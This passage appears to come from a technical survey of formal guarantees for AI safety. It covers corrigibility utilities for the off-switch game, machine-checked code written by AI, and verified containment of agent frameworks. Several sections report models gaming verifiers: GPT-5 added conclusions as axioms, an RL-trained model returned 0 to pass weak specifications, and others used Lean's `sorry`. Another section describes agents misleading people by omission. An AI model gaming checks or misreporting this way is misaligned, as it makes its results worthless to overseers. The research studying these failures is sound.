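A bonus for obeying shutdown commands will fail if the task can be worth more. If the bonus is 100, the agent will resist shutdown for a task worth 101. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction infinite priority over the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, achieves a similar effect with ordinary numbers by limiting how much the task can be worth.

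Nayebi begins with a proposition that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain kind. These environments contain an action that switches the agent off, after which it earns nothing. They also contain catastrophic states with positive rewards, and an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any real one. An agent that maximises its total reward will tamper with its rewards if it can, avoid switching off whenever it can earn more than zero by continuing, and enter the catastrophic states if they lead to a large enough reward.

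This proposition is less of an obstacle than it seems, because it assumes that the agent values the replacement rewards as much as real ones. An agent that judged its plans by its original reward function would not. Nayebi's own agent also maximises a single number, a weighted sum of five utilities, but the proposition does not apply to it because the one-step game in which Nayebi studies it has no tampering action.

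That game is a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the agent may see different things and the agent can send a message. The agent can act without approval, switch itself off, or wait for the human's decision. The weights in the last column are one set that satisfies Nayebi's conditions.

| Utility | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| U₁: deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 10 |
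| U₂: access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 | 7 |
| U₃: truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 6 |
| U₄: caution | 0 if a set of other goals remains as attainable as before, otherwise down to −1 | 5 |
| U₅: task | between −B and B | 1 |

Let α₁ to α₅ be the weights and |c_min| the smallest penalty other than zero that U₄ can give. The conditions are

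$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

With B = 1 and |c_min| = 0.5, they become 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4.

The first condition forces the agent to wait. Waiting scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, while acting without approval scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting is always better by at least 1. The second condition forces the agent to tell the truth while it waits, because a true message then scores at least 10 + 6 − 5 − 1 = 10 and a lie at most 10 − 6 + 1 = 5. The third condition makes even the smallest impact penalty outweigh any gain from the task. The score is at least 10 + 6 − 1 = 15 without a penalty and at most 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5 with the smallest one.

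Nayebi's agent therefore waits for the human's approval regardless of what it believes about the action, how often the human errs, or what each of them can see. This guarantees deference more strongly than the off-switch game does, but it would also make the car taking a toddler to preschool wait for the toddler's approval.

### How much the definitions supply

Nayebi's agent waits for approval mainly because U₁ rewards it for waiting. Suppose we remove U₁ and consider an action that leaves the switch working and has no impact penalty. The agent can tell the truth whether it acts or waits, so U₂, U₃ and U₄ are the same in both cases. The agent's choice then depends only on the task utility, as in the original off-switch game, and it will again bypass a human who makes too many mistakes.

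Other parts of the result are also built into the model. The rules of the game shut the agent down when the human refuses, so the agent never has to choose to obey. U₁ directly penalises the agent for switching itself off. In the multi-step version, Nayebi defines creating another agent so that the new agent inherits the same utilities. This would not protect against an attacker who overwrites them, and no program can decide for every modified agent whether it will ever misbehave. The proof also assumes that waiting never affects the switch and that the agent can always send a true message without an impact penalty. U₂ is unnecessary for the one-step theorem, and its weight appears in none of the three conditions.

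Building a requirement into the utility function is a legitimate way to meet it, just as a shield enforces its rule by design. Nayebi derives how large the weights must be so that no combination of the other utilities outweighs deference. Soares and colleagues also wanted the system to have no incentive to mislead its programmers in the first place. They warned that penalising deception only makes an agent look for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception does not cover.

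Nayebi's definition of truthfulness allows an agent to mislead by omission. Once the agent has to wait, its main remaining choice is what to say, and it picks the permitted message that leads to the highest expected task utility. If the task utility is wrong and favours a harmful plan, the agent can truthfully mention the money the plan would save and leave out the factory it would close. Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can omit crucial information, and relies on U₄ to prevent irreversible actions that the human has not explicitly approved. But the omission could lead the human to approve the plan.

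### Errors in learned utilities

In practice, a developer would have to train networks to estimate the five utilities. Let ε_ctrl be the most by which the agent's expected score on the true utilities falls short of the best possible score. Replacing an unapproved action with waiting raises the score by at least Δ₁ = 1. If the agent acted without approval or switched itself off with probability p, it would therefore fall short by at least pΔ₁, so p is at most ε_ctrl/Δ₁. The same argument works for lies, with a margin Δ₂ = 5, and for impact penalties, with Δ₃ = 0.5. Nayebi adds the three probabilities and allows for the largest error ε_model in the learned sum of utilities:

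$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

The argument above needs only ε_ctrl, so including the second error term makes the bound more cautious than necessary. With the example weights, the first bracket is 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the bound on the probability of failure is 16 per cent. To guarantee at most one failure in 1,000, the second bracket would have to be about 0.0003, while the total score ranges from −29 to 17.

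The errors are also hard to measure. The developer cannot calculate ε_ctrl without the true utilities, and ε_model is the largest error over all possible histories. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, so large errors in rare situations remain possible, as with the retina networks and the new camera.

The guarantee becomes much weaker over many steps, because changing one action can affect all later rewards. Each margin must then exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score per step, where γ is the discount factor. For |c_min| = 0.5, Nayebi calculates that suitable weights exist if γ is below 0.2, but the true limit is lower. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so the largest possible score is more than 4α₄, while the margin Δ₃ is less than 0.5α₄. γ must therefore be below 0.06, which means the agent values a reward at the next step at less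 than 6 per cent of an immediate one. The bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of steps. With γ = 0.04, five steps multiply it by about 400,000. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards for agents with a higher γ.

### Corrigible but harmful

A corrigible agent can still do harm if nobody corrects it. Nayebi proves with two examples that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other. In the first, an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth, receives approval and causes a loss of 2. In the second, the action is worth slightly more than zero and shutdown is worth zero. An agent that disables its switch and acts immediately benefits the human but is not corrigible.

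The first example violates both vigilance and caution. If both conditions hold, Carey and Everitt's theorem implies that Nayebi's ideal agent benefits the human in the one-step game. The agent still benefits the human when errors are small. If B is 1 and the expected task utility is 0.5 when the agent does not fail, the example weights guarantee a benefit as long as ε_ctrl + 4ε_model is at most about 0.10.

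Nayebi's corresponding bound for many steps is almost vacuous. It requires the lowest expected task utility at any step without a failure to be at least B, the highest value the task utility can take. Even if the two are equal, the formula allows no error.

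## Programs written by AI with machine-checked proofs

It is hard to prove much about what a trained network will do, but the programs it writes are easier to check. A program's text determines what it does on every input, so a checker can examine it without any information about its author. If a language model supplies a program with a proof, and a sound checker accepts the proof, the program meets its specification even if the model is unreliable or adversarial. This is an attractive way to get guarantees from an untrusted system, but it depends on the specification being right.

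### A verified program in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The following Dafny method is meant to find the largest number in an array:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
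  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The specification consists of the `requires` and `ensures` lines. The `requires` line is the precondition, which limits the valid inputs to arrays with at least one element. The `ensures` line is the postcondition that no element is larger than the result `m`. The code goes through the array and keeps the largest number found so far. The `invariant` lines never run, but are the part of the proof that the author has to supply.

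Dafny turns all this into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. The proof has the same steps as the one for Euclid's algorithm: the invariants hold at the start, every pass preserves them, they imply the postcondition at the end, and the loop must stop. If P is the precondition, Q the postcondition and M(x) the method's output for the input x, a successful check establishes

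$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, M(x))$$

Adding `m := m + 1;` as the last line makes the method return a wrong answer for every array, but the method still verifies, because a number one above the largest element is also at least as large as every element. The specification doesn't require m to occur in the array. If that requirement is added as a second postcondition, with a matching invariant, only one output is possible for each array, and Dafny rejects the extra line.

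Verus does a similar job for Rust programs, where proofs also have to deal with machine-level details such as numbers that grow too large for their storage. In Lean, a proof assistant, users write more of the proof themselves, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This usually takes more work than using Dafny, but users have to trust less software.

### seL4, HACMS and IronFleet

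People produced machine-checked proofs for real systems long before language models could. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented a proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel, about 8,700 lines, does what its formal specification requires. The US military research agency DARPA later used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including the unmanned helicopter Little Bird. A team of professional hackers started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system but failed to reach the flight controls from there.

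That is good evidence that the kernel kept the parts of the system separate in practice as well as in theory. But the proofs assume that the hardware works as documented, and they do not show that the flight software flies the helicopter well.

The specification can also be faulty. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three formally verified distributed systems and found faults in their specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes the fault in one of them, IronFleet, which was written in Dafny. A client resends its request when a reply is lost, so IronFleet's code checked for repeats and carried out each request only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check with a small patch, and the broken system still passed verification. If the request had been to pay £100 into an account, a lost reply could have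 caused a payment of £200.

IronFleet's original code handled repeats correctly, so the fault had done no harm, but the proof would not have caught a later change that broke this feature. Fonseca and colleagues concluded that formal verification requires techniques for testing specifications. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug allowed an incorrect implementation to verify.

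### How well models write verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use "vericoding" to mean generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean and tested nine language models on those that passed their quality checks. They scored a large Lean set separately because its specifications were weaker. A model usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

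*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder set of tasks based on 77 textbook algorithms, such as finding the maximum flow through a network, with equivalent specifications in all three languages. A language model also judged whether each verified program used the algorithm the task described. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
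| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2 | 44.3 | 26.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex, verified | 49.4 | 14.3 | 23.4 |
| the same, verified and judged to be as described | 42.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash, verified | 55.8 | 26.0 | 9.1 |
| the same, verified and judged to be as described | 40.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |

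The often-quoted 82 per cent for Dafny is the share of tasks that at least one model solved, so a developer using a single model should expect a lower rate. The rates for GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Flash are not quite comparable, because GPT-5.3 Codex had eight rounds of repair and Gemini 3 Flash had 15.

Some of the programs that verified but failed the judge's check relied on cheats, such as assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows, or using Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Others used a simpler algorithm than the one requested, which matters if the user wanted the requested algorithm for its speed, but not if the user cares only about the output.

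On easier problems, models have improved very quickly. CLEVER is a set of 161 short programming problems in Lean, each with a specification written by people. When Bursuc and colleagues included them in their benchmark, GPT-5 solved 3.7 per cent. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the same problems to newer models that worked as agents and could use Lean's tools. GPT-5.4 solved 105 of the 161 problems (65 per cent), writing a program for each and proving that it met the specification. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 104, and Kimi K2.5 solved 77. Better tools and more time probably explain part of the increase.

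But the agents also found apparent errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed every finding and accepted them all. GPT-5.4 had proved programs correct for 33 of the problems with flawed specifications, almost a third of its successes. On the 78 problems with no known defect, it succeeded on 72, or 92 per cent.

Of the 80 errors, 48 came from how the specification was encoded in Lean. In 15 problems, for example, the specification used "P and Q" where it should have used "if P, then Q". Suppose a function should return 0 if its input list is empty. If the specification instead requires that the list be empty and the result be 0, no program can satisfy it, because no result is acceptable for a non-empty list. Other specifications were too weak or were based on a misreading of the problem's description. Two tasks depended on unsolved mathematical conjectures.

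Specialists wrote these specifications to test verified code, so the error rate is a warning to anyone who expects people to write the specifications while AI writes the programs. However, the agents found the errors, and corrections to CLEVER are under way.

### Certificates of strength and weakness

Silva and colleagues built DafnyCert to check whether a Dafny specification is strong, allowing exactly one output for each valid input, or weak, allowing more than one for some valid input. They classify vacuous and unsatisfiable specifications separately, so neither counts as strong.

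To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert writes a small test method that calls the original method twice with the same input and asserts that the two outputs are equal. This looks trivial, since the original method is deterministic and will return the same output both times. But when Dafny verifies a method that calls another, it uses only the other method's specification and ignores its code. So Dafny has to prove

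$$\forall x \in X\ \ \forall y, y':\quad Q(x,y) \wedge Q(x,y') \Rightarrow y = y'$$

where X is the set of valid inputs. The formula says that the specification allows at most one output for each of them. The original method has already passed verification, so at least one output exists as well. For the first version of `Largest`, the test would fail, because the specification allows both the largest element and any number above it.

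A test can fail because Dafny missed a proof, so to show that the specification is weak, DafnyCert needs a second program that meets it and an input on which the two programs return different outputs. It creates candidates, called mutants, by making small changes to the original code, such as adding 1 to a number or swapping two elements of a list, or by replacing the whole body with default values. DafnyCert keeps the mutants that verify, runs them on up to 200 valid inputs, and compares their outputs with the original's.

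One of the methods calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its code is correct, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. DafnyCert replaced the code with a single line that always returns 0, and the new program still passed verification. A ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 needs 462 new rungs, at heights 1 to 462, but the new program returns 0. The benchmark that supplied the method had labelled this specification as strong.

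A separate validator checks every certificate, so Silva and colleagues did not have to trust whoever produced it. The validator confirms that nobody has altered the original method or its specification, rejects unproved assumptions, and runs Dafny again. DafnyCert certified 3,570 of 3,910 methods automatically. Silva and colleagues completed four more by hand, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 produced valid certificates for the other 336 for about $90. The trusted base consists of Dafny, the validator, and the assumption that valid inputs exist for each specification certified as strong, because the validator's check for vacuity cannot catch every case.

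Of the 3,910 specifications, 3,323 (85 per cent) were weak and 587 were strong. All 3,910 methods had passed verification.

### What the 85 per cent represents

The figure comes from two collections of short, self-contained benchmark problems, so it does not estimate the share of all verified software with a weak specification. Language models wrote the code and specifications in both collections that Silva and colleagues used. The larger one, VeriEquivBench, contributed 3,692 methods, of which 89 per cent had weak specifications. Its makers had asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification for each problem, so many of the weak ones are deliberate. In the smaller collection, Dafny-Synthesis, only 51 of 218 specifications (23 per cent) were weak.

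Among the VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 359 were labelled "strong", but 252 of these (70 per cent) were weak. The labels record only which kind of specification the model was asked to write, so the model usually failed when asked for a strong one. In Dafny-Synthesis, people judged by hand whether each specification captured the task, and 19 that they called strong were weak. A specification that allows several outputs cannot capture a task that has only one right answer.

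A weak specification can also be what somebody wants. If a program has to find a shortest route and there are two, either will do, and requiring a particular one would only make the programmer's work harder. A helper method may need to guarantee only that its result is not negative, if the rest of the program relies on nothing else. DafnyCert shows that a specification leaves a choice open, but somebody still has to decide whether that choice matters. It clearly matters for the ladder problem, which has a single right answer.

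A strong specification can also be wrong. If the second version of `Largest` required the smallest element instead, it would be just as strong but wrong for every array whose elements are not all equal. Silva and colleagues found one specification in Dafny-Synthesis that allowed only one output for each input, but not the output the task described.

### Do models exploit the gap?

A model that writes both the specification and the proof could make its task easier by changing the specification. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models do this in logic problems. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 a set of 303 problems, each with several premises and a conclusion in English. The models had to translate these into Lean and prove the conclusion true or false, or report that it was uncertain. A model could cheat by adding the conclusion to the premises.

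When the models translated and proved in a single pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. They told the models which answer to prove, sometimes a wrong one, and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, but the models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Kim and colleagues used a language model to classify 124 wrong answers, 95 of which came from faithful translations. The hint raised the share of unfaithful translations among the errors from 16 to 35 per cent, although the numbers were small.

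The results changed when Kim and colleagues separated the two stages, having the model first translate the problem and then prove the conclusion from its own translation. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. In more than half of these cases, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to do this after its first attempts at a proof had failed. It did not always claim success, and in one case it added the conclusion as an axiom, obtained a valid proof, and still answered "uncertain".

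DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed a translation at the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the first. In the problem that GPT-5 had called uncertain, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that one interpretation of a premise would make the theorem trivial, then chose that interpretation. Such errors are harder to catch than second-stage changes because the translation stays the same afterward. The language model that judged the translations also missed some errors, including one that turned a design "by Max" into a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues therefore detected no systematic gaming in the single-pass test, but their methods could have missed some.

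Training can make a model much more likely to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a small language model whenever Dafny verified its program, with partial reward for code that compiled but did not verify. The average reward on problems held back from training rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but when Tan examined the answers to five of these problems, much of the improvement came from poor specifications. In a problem about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the model had learned to return 0.

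In another problem, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, so the model called it. That program would give a user the right result, but writing it doesn't train the model to solve the problem. Tan then used another model's ratings to remove tasks that were too easy or had poor specifications, which left 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark. On this harder set, the average held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and later fell to 0.097.

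This is the same problem as in CoastRunners, except that here the verifier determines the reward. The models in Kim and colleagues' single-pass test could admit failure without penalty, whereas Tan's model earned the full reward only when its program verified. This difference in incentives plausibly explains the difference in behaviour, but the models and tasks also differed, and five problems are too few to show how common the exploitation was.

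The agents in the CLEVER audit could also report a faulty task, and often did. Claude reported a problem instead of a proof in 48 cases and attributed 42 of these to the specification. But it also proved programs correct against 34 flawed specifications without reporting a problem at that stage. These proofs weren't necessarily exploitation, because a correct program can satisfy a specification that is too weak, but they show that a successful proof is a poor test of the specification.

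Models also sometimes cheat when they write specifications for existing code. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on C programs that already contained a property to prove. Some outputs passed only by exploiting the prover or ignoring the surrounding code. Excluding them lowered the measured accuracy by about 20 per cent.

### Testing the specification

The quickest way to test a specification is to check whether a program that does nothing useful satisfies it. Silva and colleagues report that, in a sample with 431 weak specifications, replacing the whole program with default values exposed more than two thirds of them. A developer could run this check in seconds, before anyone attempts a proof.

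Other mutations catch subtler faults, such as a specification that determines which elements a list contains but not their order. A mutant that verifies only suggests that the specification is weak, because the mutant may behave exactly like the original program. In `Largest`, replacing `a[i] > m` with `a[i] >= m` does not change the output. Among 324 methods that DafnyCert could not certify, classifying a specification as weak whenever any mutant verified was barely better than guessing. DafnyCert avoids this problem by looking for an input on which the mutant's output differs from the original's, but it can miss a weakness if it never tries such an input.

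Another obvious safeguard is to have different authors write the specification and the proof. Telling a model to leave the specification alone is not enough, since Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed it anyway, but simply comparing the two versions caught these changes. DafnyCert's validator goes further and rejects any certificate in which the protected text has changed by even one character. This check prevents a model from adding the conclusion as an axiom. The model can still exploit a weakness that was in the specification from the start, and the check does not help if the first translation was wrong.

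Two authors could also write specifications independently and have a machine prove that they are equivalent. CLEVER scores models this way, but Sosso and colleagues found that the method often rejects good specifications. For 13 problems, the reference was sound, but the English description allowed other reasonable readings and none of Claude's specifications matched the reference. The specifications usually differed on inputs at the edge of what the description covered. When asked to write down every reasonable reading of 105 descriptions, Claude produced 290 specifications, of which only 15 matched the reference. Such differences may help a developer see which question to ask the customer.

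Equivalence can also hold vacuously. CLEVER requires a proof that every program f satisfies one specification if and only if it satisfies the other:

$$\forall f:\quad \big(\forall x\ P(f,x)\big) \Leftrightarrow \big(\forall x\ Q(f,x)\big)$$

Here P and Q are the two complete specifications. If no program can satisfy either of them, both sides of the equivalence are false for every f, so the equivalence is true. Claude proved two such equivalences for flawed problems. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately for each input, or requiring a program that satisfies each one. *SkillForge* (2026), which presents a system that generates verified Dafny programs, separately reports the share of programs that verify and the share that also match a reference program.

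Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what a person wants into a specification that a machine can check. In 2026 he described it as a grand challenge for reliable coding with AI agents. No proof can establish that the specification matches the person's intention, but examples can provide evidence. Silva and colleagues describe a measure of specification quality that Lahiri proposed in 2024. It starts from tests with known correct outputs and alters those outputs. A good specification should accept the correct outputs and reject the altered ones.

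For the ladder, a test might list 462 as the right answer when the only rung is at height 463 and the maximum step is 1. The specification should reject 461 for the same input. "At least 0" accepts both answers, which exposes the fault without a second program or a proof. Most people would also find it easier to confirm the number 462 than to read a page of logic.

The method needs good tests, which verified projects often lack, according to Silva and colleagues. The tests can also miss the same cases as the specification. If every test uses a ladder whose rungs are too far apart, the tests won't reveal that the specification allows a program to add ten rungs to a ladder that needs none.

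## Checking every action or program of an AI agent against fixed rules

An AI agent chooses a new action at every step, so a proof about a finished program guarantees little about its behavior. The agent consists of a language model and a framework, the ordinary software that turns the model's output into file reads, emails or payments. The framework can check each action before carrying it out, much as a shield does for a learning agent. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that a framework of this kind enforces its rules whatever the model does.

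Agents also ask to run programs they have written, and someone may want to judge a whole program before it starts. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no fixed set of checkable rules can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. The two results are consistent because they concern different questions.

### A model that may do anything

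Moon and Varshney write their proof in Dafny and represent the language model as a method without a body. The declaration specifies only that the method returns a value of type Action, so the proof must hold for every value of that type. It therefore needs no assumption about the model's training, abilities or aims, and it holds even if the model is hostile.

The framework responds to each action with a boundary event, such as reading a file or calling a tool. If it rejects the action, the event is "no effect". The specification is a policy Π(s, a, e, s′) that determines whether event e is acceptable when the framework is in state s, receives action a and moves to state s′. The state can record earlier events, so a policy could forbid sending email after the agent has read a private file.

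The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. The abstract model M contains little more than the rules, while the operational model I describes how the software works. Moon and Varshney make these assumptions:

- M keeps its policy Π_M at every step, for every sequence of actions.
- M and I start in corresponding states.
- If M and I are in corresponding states and I takes a step, M can take a step with the same action and a corresponding event, after which their states correspond again.
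- Whenever two steps match in this way and M's step satisfies Π_M, I's step satisfies its own policy Π_I.

The soundness theorem then states that

$$\forall a_0,a_1,a_2,\ldots\ \ \forall i:\quad \Pi_I(s_i,\,a_i,\,e_i,\,s_{i+1})$$

where the states s and events e are those of I. The proof is an induction. The two models start in corresponding states. If they correspond after i steps, the third assumption supplies a matching step of M for the next step of I, and they correspond after i + 1 steps too. This builds a run of M with exactly the actions that the language model chose. M keeps its policy in that run because it does so for every sequence of actions, and the last assumption carries the result over to I.

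Dafny checks all four assumptions for a particular framework. It cannot check what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, the assumption that every effect the agent has on the world goes through the framework. This assumption is part of the trusted base, along with the policy, the definition of which states and events correspond, Dafny and its compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the model's actions to the framework.

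### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines of code. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of processing steps, and the action each step returns determines which step runs next. The verified version has four kinds of action and enforces three rules: the agent may read only files in its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a set number of steps.

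Claude models wrote the specification, the operational model and the proofs. A model given the code might merely redescribe it in the specification, so Moon and Varshney withheld the code while the model derived the safety property. They also required every proof to pass three tests before the final verification. The files had to be well formed, and Dafny had to reject both a version with the main content of the proof removed and a version with a deliberate mistake.

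They tried this on an agent that reads files and on one that looks up documents to answer questions, in four runs, some without the information barrier. Dafny verified every path through both agents, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Moon and Varshney also fed the compiled Python program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

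One of the successful proofs was vacuous for the most important requirement, that the document agent open only documents on an approved list. The specification template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the code was hidden, the model recorded document reads in the tool-call field, so the rule about approved tools became a rule about approved documents. When the code was visible, the model left the field empty because this agent made no tool calls. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the list was then true because there were no recorded calls, and nothing restricted which documents the agent could open. Both versions passed all three tests. Moon and Varshney suggest checking that it is possible for the lists in a policy to contain something, which resembles Lamport's advice to check that it is possible for a process to use the printer.

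The file rule in the published proof requires that each file's path start with the workspace's path. If the workspace is /work, the path /work/../private/keys meets this condition, even though ".." means "go up one folder" and the file is outside the workspace. To confine file access to the workspace, the framework would have to resolve such paths before checking them.

### Effects outside the interface and content inside it

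If the agent can reach the network through another part of the program, the theorem does not apply to what it sends that way. It also does not cover faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let an ordinary process gain extra privileges. They recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage from such faults.

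The guarantee also depends on how narrow the actions are. If one of the approved tools is a command line, the theorem shows only that the agent used the command line, which it could use to delete files or copy them elsewhere. A framework that offers only narrow actions, such as "read a file in /work" and "add a row to this table", allows a much stronger guarantee, but its agent can do fewer jobs.

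Even when an agent is limited to narrow actions, it can use a permitted action to do harm, for example by lying in an email it is allowed to send to a customer. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method because enforcing rules about them would require interpreting what the agent writes. Their evaluation also does not measure how much useful work an agent can do under the rules.

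Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules such a gate can enforce if it must decide before each action and must not interfere with an agent that keeps the rule. These are the safety properties for which the gate can determine, from the actions so far, whether the rule has been broken. For example, a gate can enforce "no payment happens before a confirmation", but not "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed.

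Ray's gate can also enforce a daily limit on transfers. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers is harder to enforce, because it relies on a classifier to recognise personal data, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong. Calibrating the classifier on known violations can bound how often it misses one, but the gate may have to block everything to meet that bound, and the bound does not hold against an attacker who disguises the data.

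Other systems enforce rules similarly. *AgentSpec* (2025) guarantees a fixed response when a chosen event meets a condition, such as asking the user to confirm a large payment. VeriGuard verifies generated policy code. According to Ray, papers on such systems report how often agents broke the rules in tests.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A gate checks an agent's actions one at a time. To approve a whole program, a gatekeeper must predict everything the program will do, including whether it will ever stop on a given input. That is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program and input.

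Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops on that input. If a program D could do this, we could write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. G runs forever if D outputs "stops" and stops if D outputs "runs forever". When G receives its own code, D's output about G is therefore wrong, because G does the opposite.

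We can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no procedure can confirm that a program runs forever in every case where it does. If one existed, we could solve the halting problem by running it alongside the program until either the program stopped or the procedure confirmed that the program never would.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, where non-trivial means that some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a program that runs forever without output lacks the property, and a program q has it. Then, for any program M, the program "run M, and when M stops, behave like q" has the property exactly if M stops, so a method that could always tell whether a program has the property would also solve the halting problem. If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works for the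 property's negation. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, and some of these are easy to check, such as whether the text contains the word "delete".

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the argument to harm. Their program runs an arbitrary computation in isolation and then calls a routine that harms people. The program does harm if and only if the computation stops, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will do harm. They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligent machine, since it could run any program.

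The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about containment depends on a very demanding definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if the control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it in all other cases. A strategy that sometimes blocks a harmless action fails this definition, even if it prevents all harm. The theorem also shows only that no single method works for all programs, so it may still be possible to judge a particular program.

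### The rulebook theorem

Pérez-Acle asks what a gatekeeper can achieve with evidence. The gatekeeper may read a program's code, run it for as long as he likes, and consult a rulebook. A rulebook approves a program p if there is a certificate c, such as a proof, that a checking program V accepts:

$$A=\{\,p:\ \exists c\ \ V(p,c)=1\,\}$$

V must always finish, but the time needed to find a certificate need not be known in advance. The rulebook is sound if it approves only safe programs. Here a safe program is one that never takes a particular forbidden action, such as wiping the disk.

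Every sound rulebook leaves out some safe programs. Suppose one approved them all. For any computation M, the program "run M, then wipe the disk" is safe exactly if M never stops. If M never stops, the rulebook has a certificate for this program, and we could find it by trying all certificates in turn. We could then confirm, for every computation that never stops, that it never stops, which is impossible.

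The program is the one Alfonseca and colleagues used. A concrete version checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and wipes the disk if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Under Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. Certifying this program would require proving the conjecture.

Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because the gatekeeper can confirm each one by running it until it wipes the disk. Pérez-Acle shows that this method does not extend to two other kinds of rule, confidentiality and response. A confidentiality rule requires a program to publish the same values whichever of two secrets it receives, though the time it takes may differ. A response rule requires the program to eventually answer every input. The table gives the programs that prove each case.

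| Rule | Complies exactly if the puzzle has no solution | Breaks the rule exactly if the puzzle has no solution |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Solve the puzzle, then wipe the disk | None, because running a program reveals any violation |
| Confidentiality | Solve the puzzle, then publish the secret | For secret 0, publish 0; for secret 1, solve the puzzle, then publish 0 |
| Response | On input n, work on the puzzle for n steps; run forever if this solves it, otherwise answer | Solve the puzzle, then answer |

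For each of the three rules, no rulebook can certify every program that complies (middle column). For confidentiality and response, no rulebook can certify every program that violates the rule either (last column).

Pérez-Acle also proves that a rule about visible behaviour allows complete certification of compliance only if a finite record of events can permanently establish that the program complies. One such rule is that the program must publish a signed statement before it does anything else, because once it has done so, no later action can change that.

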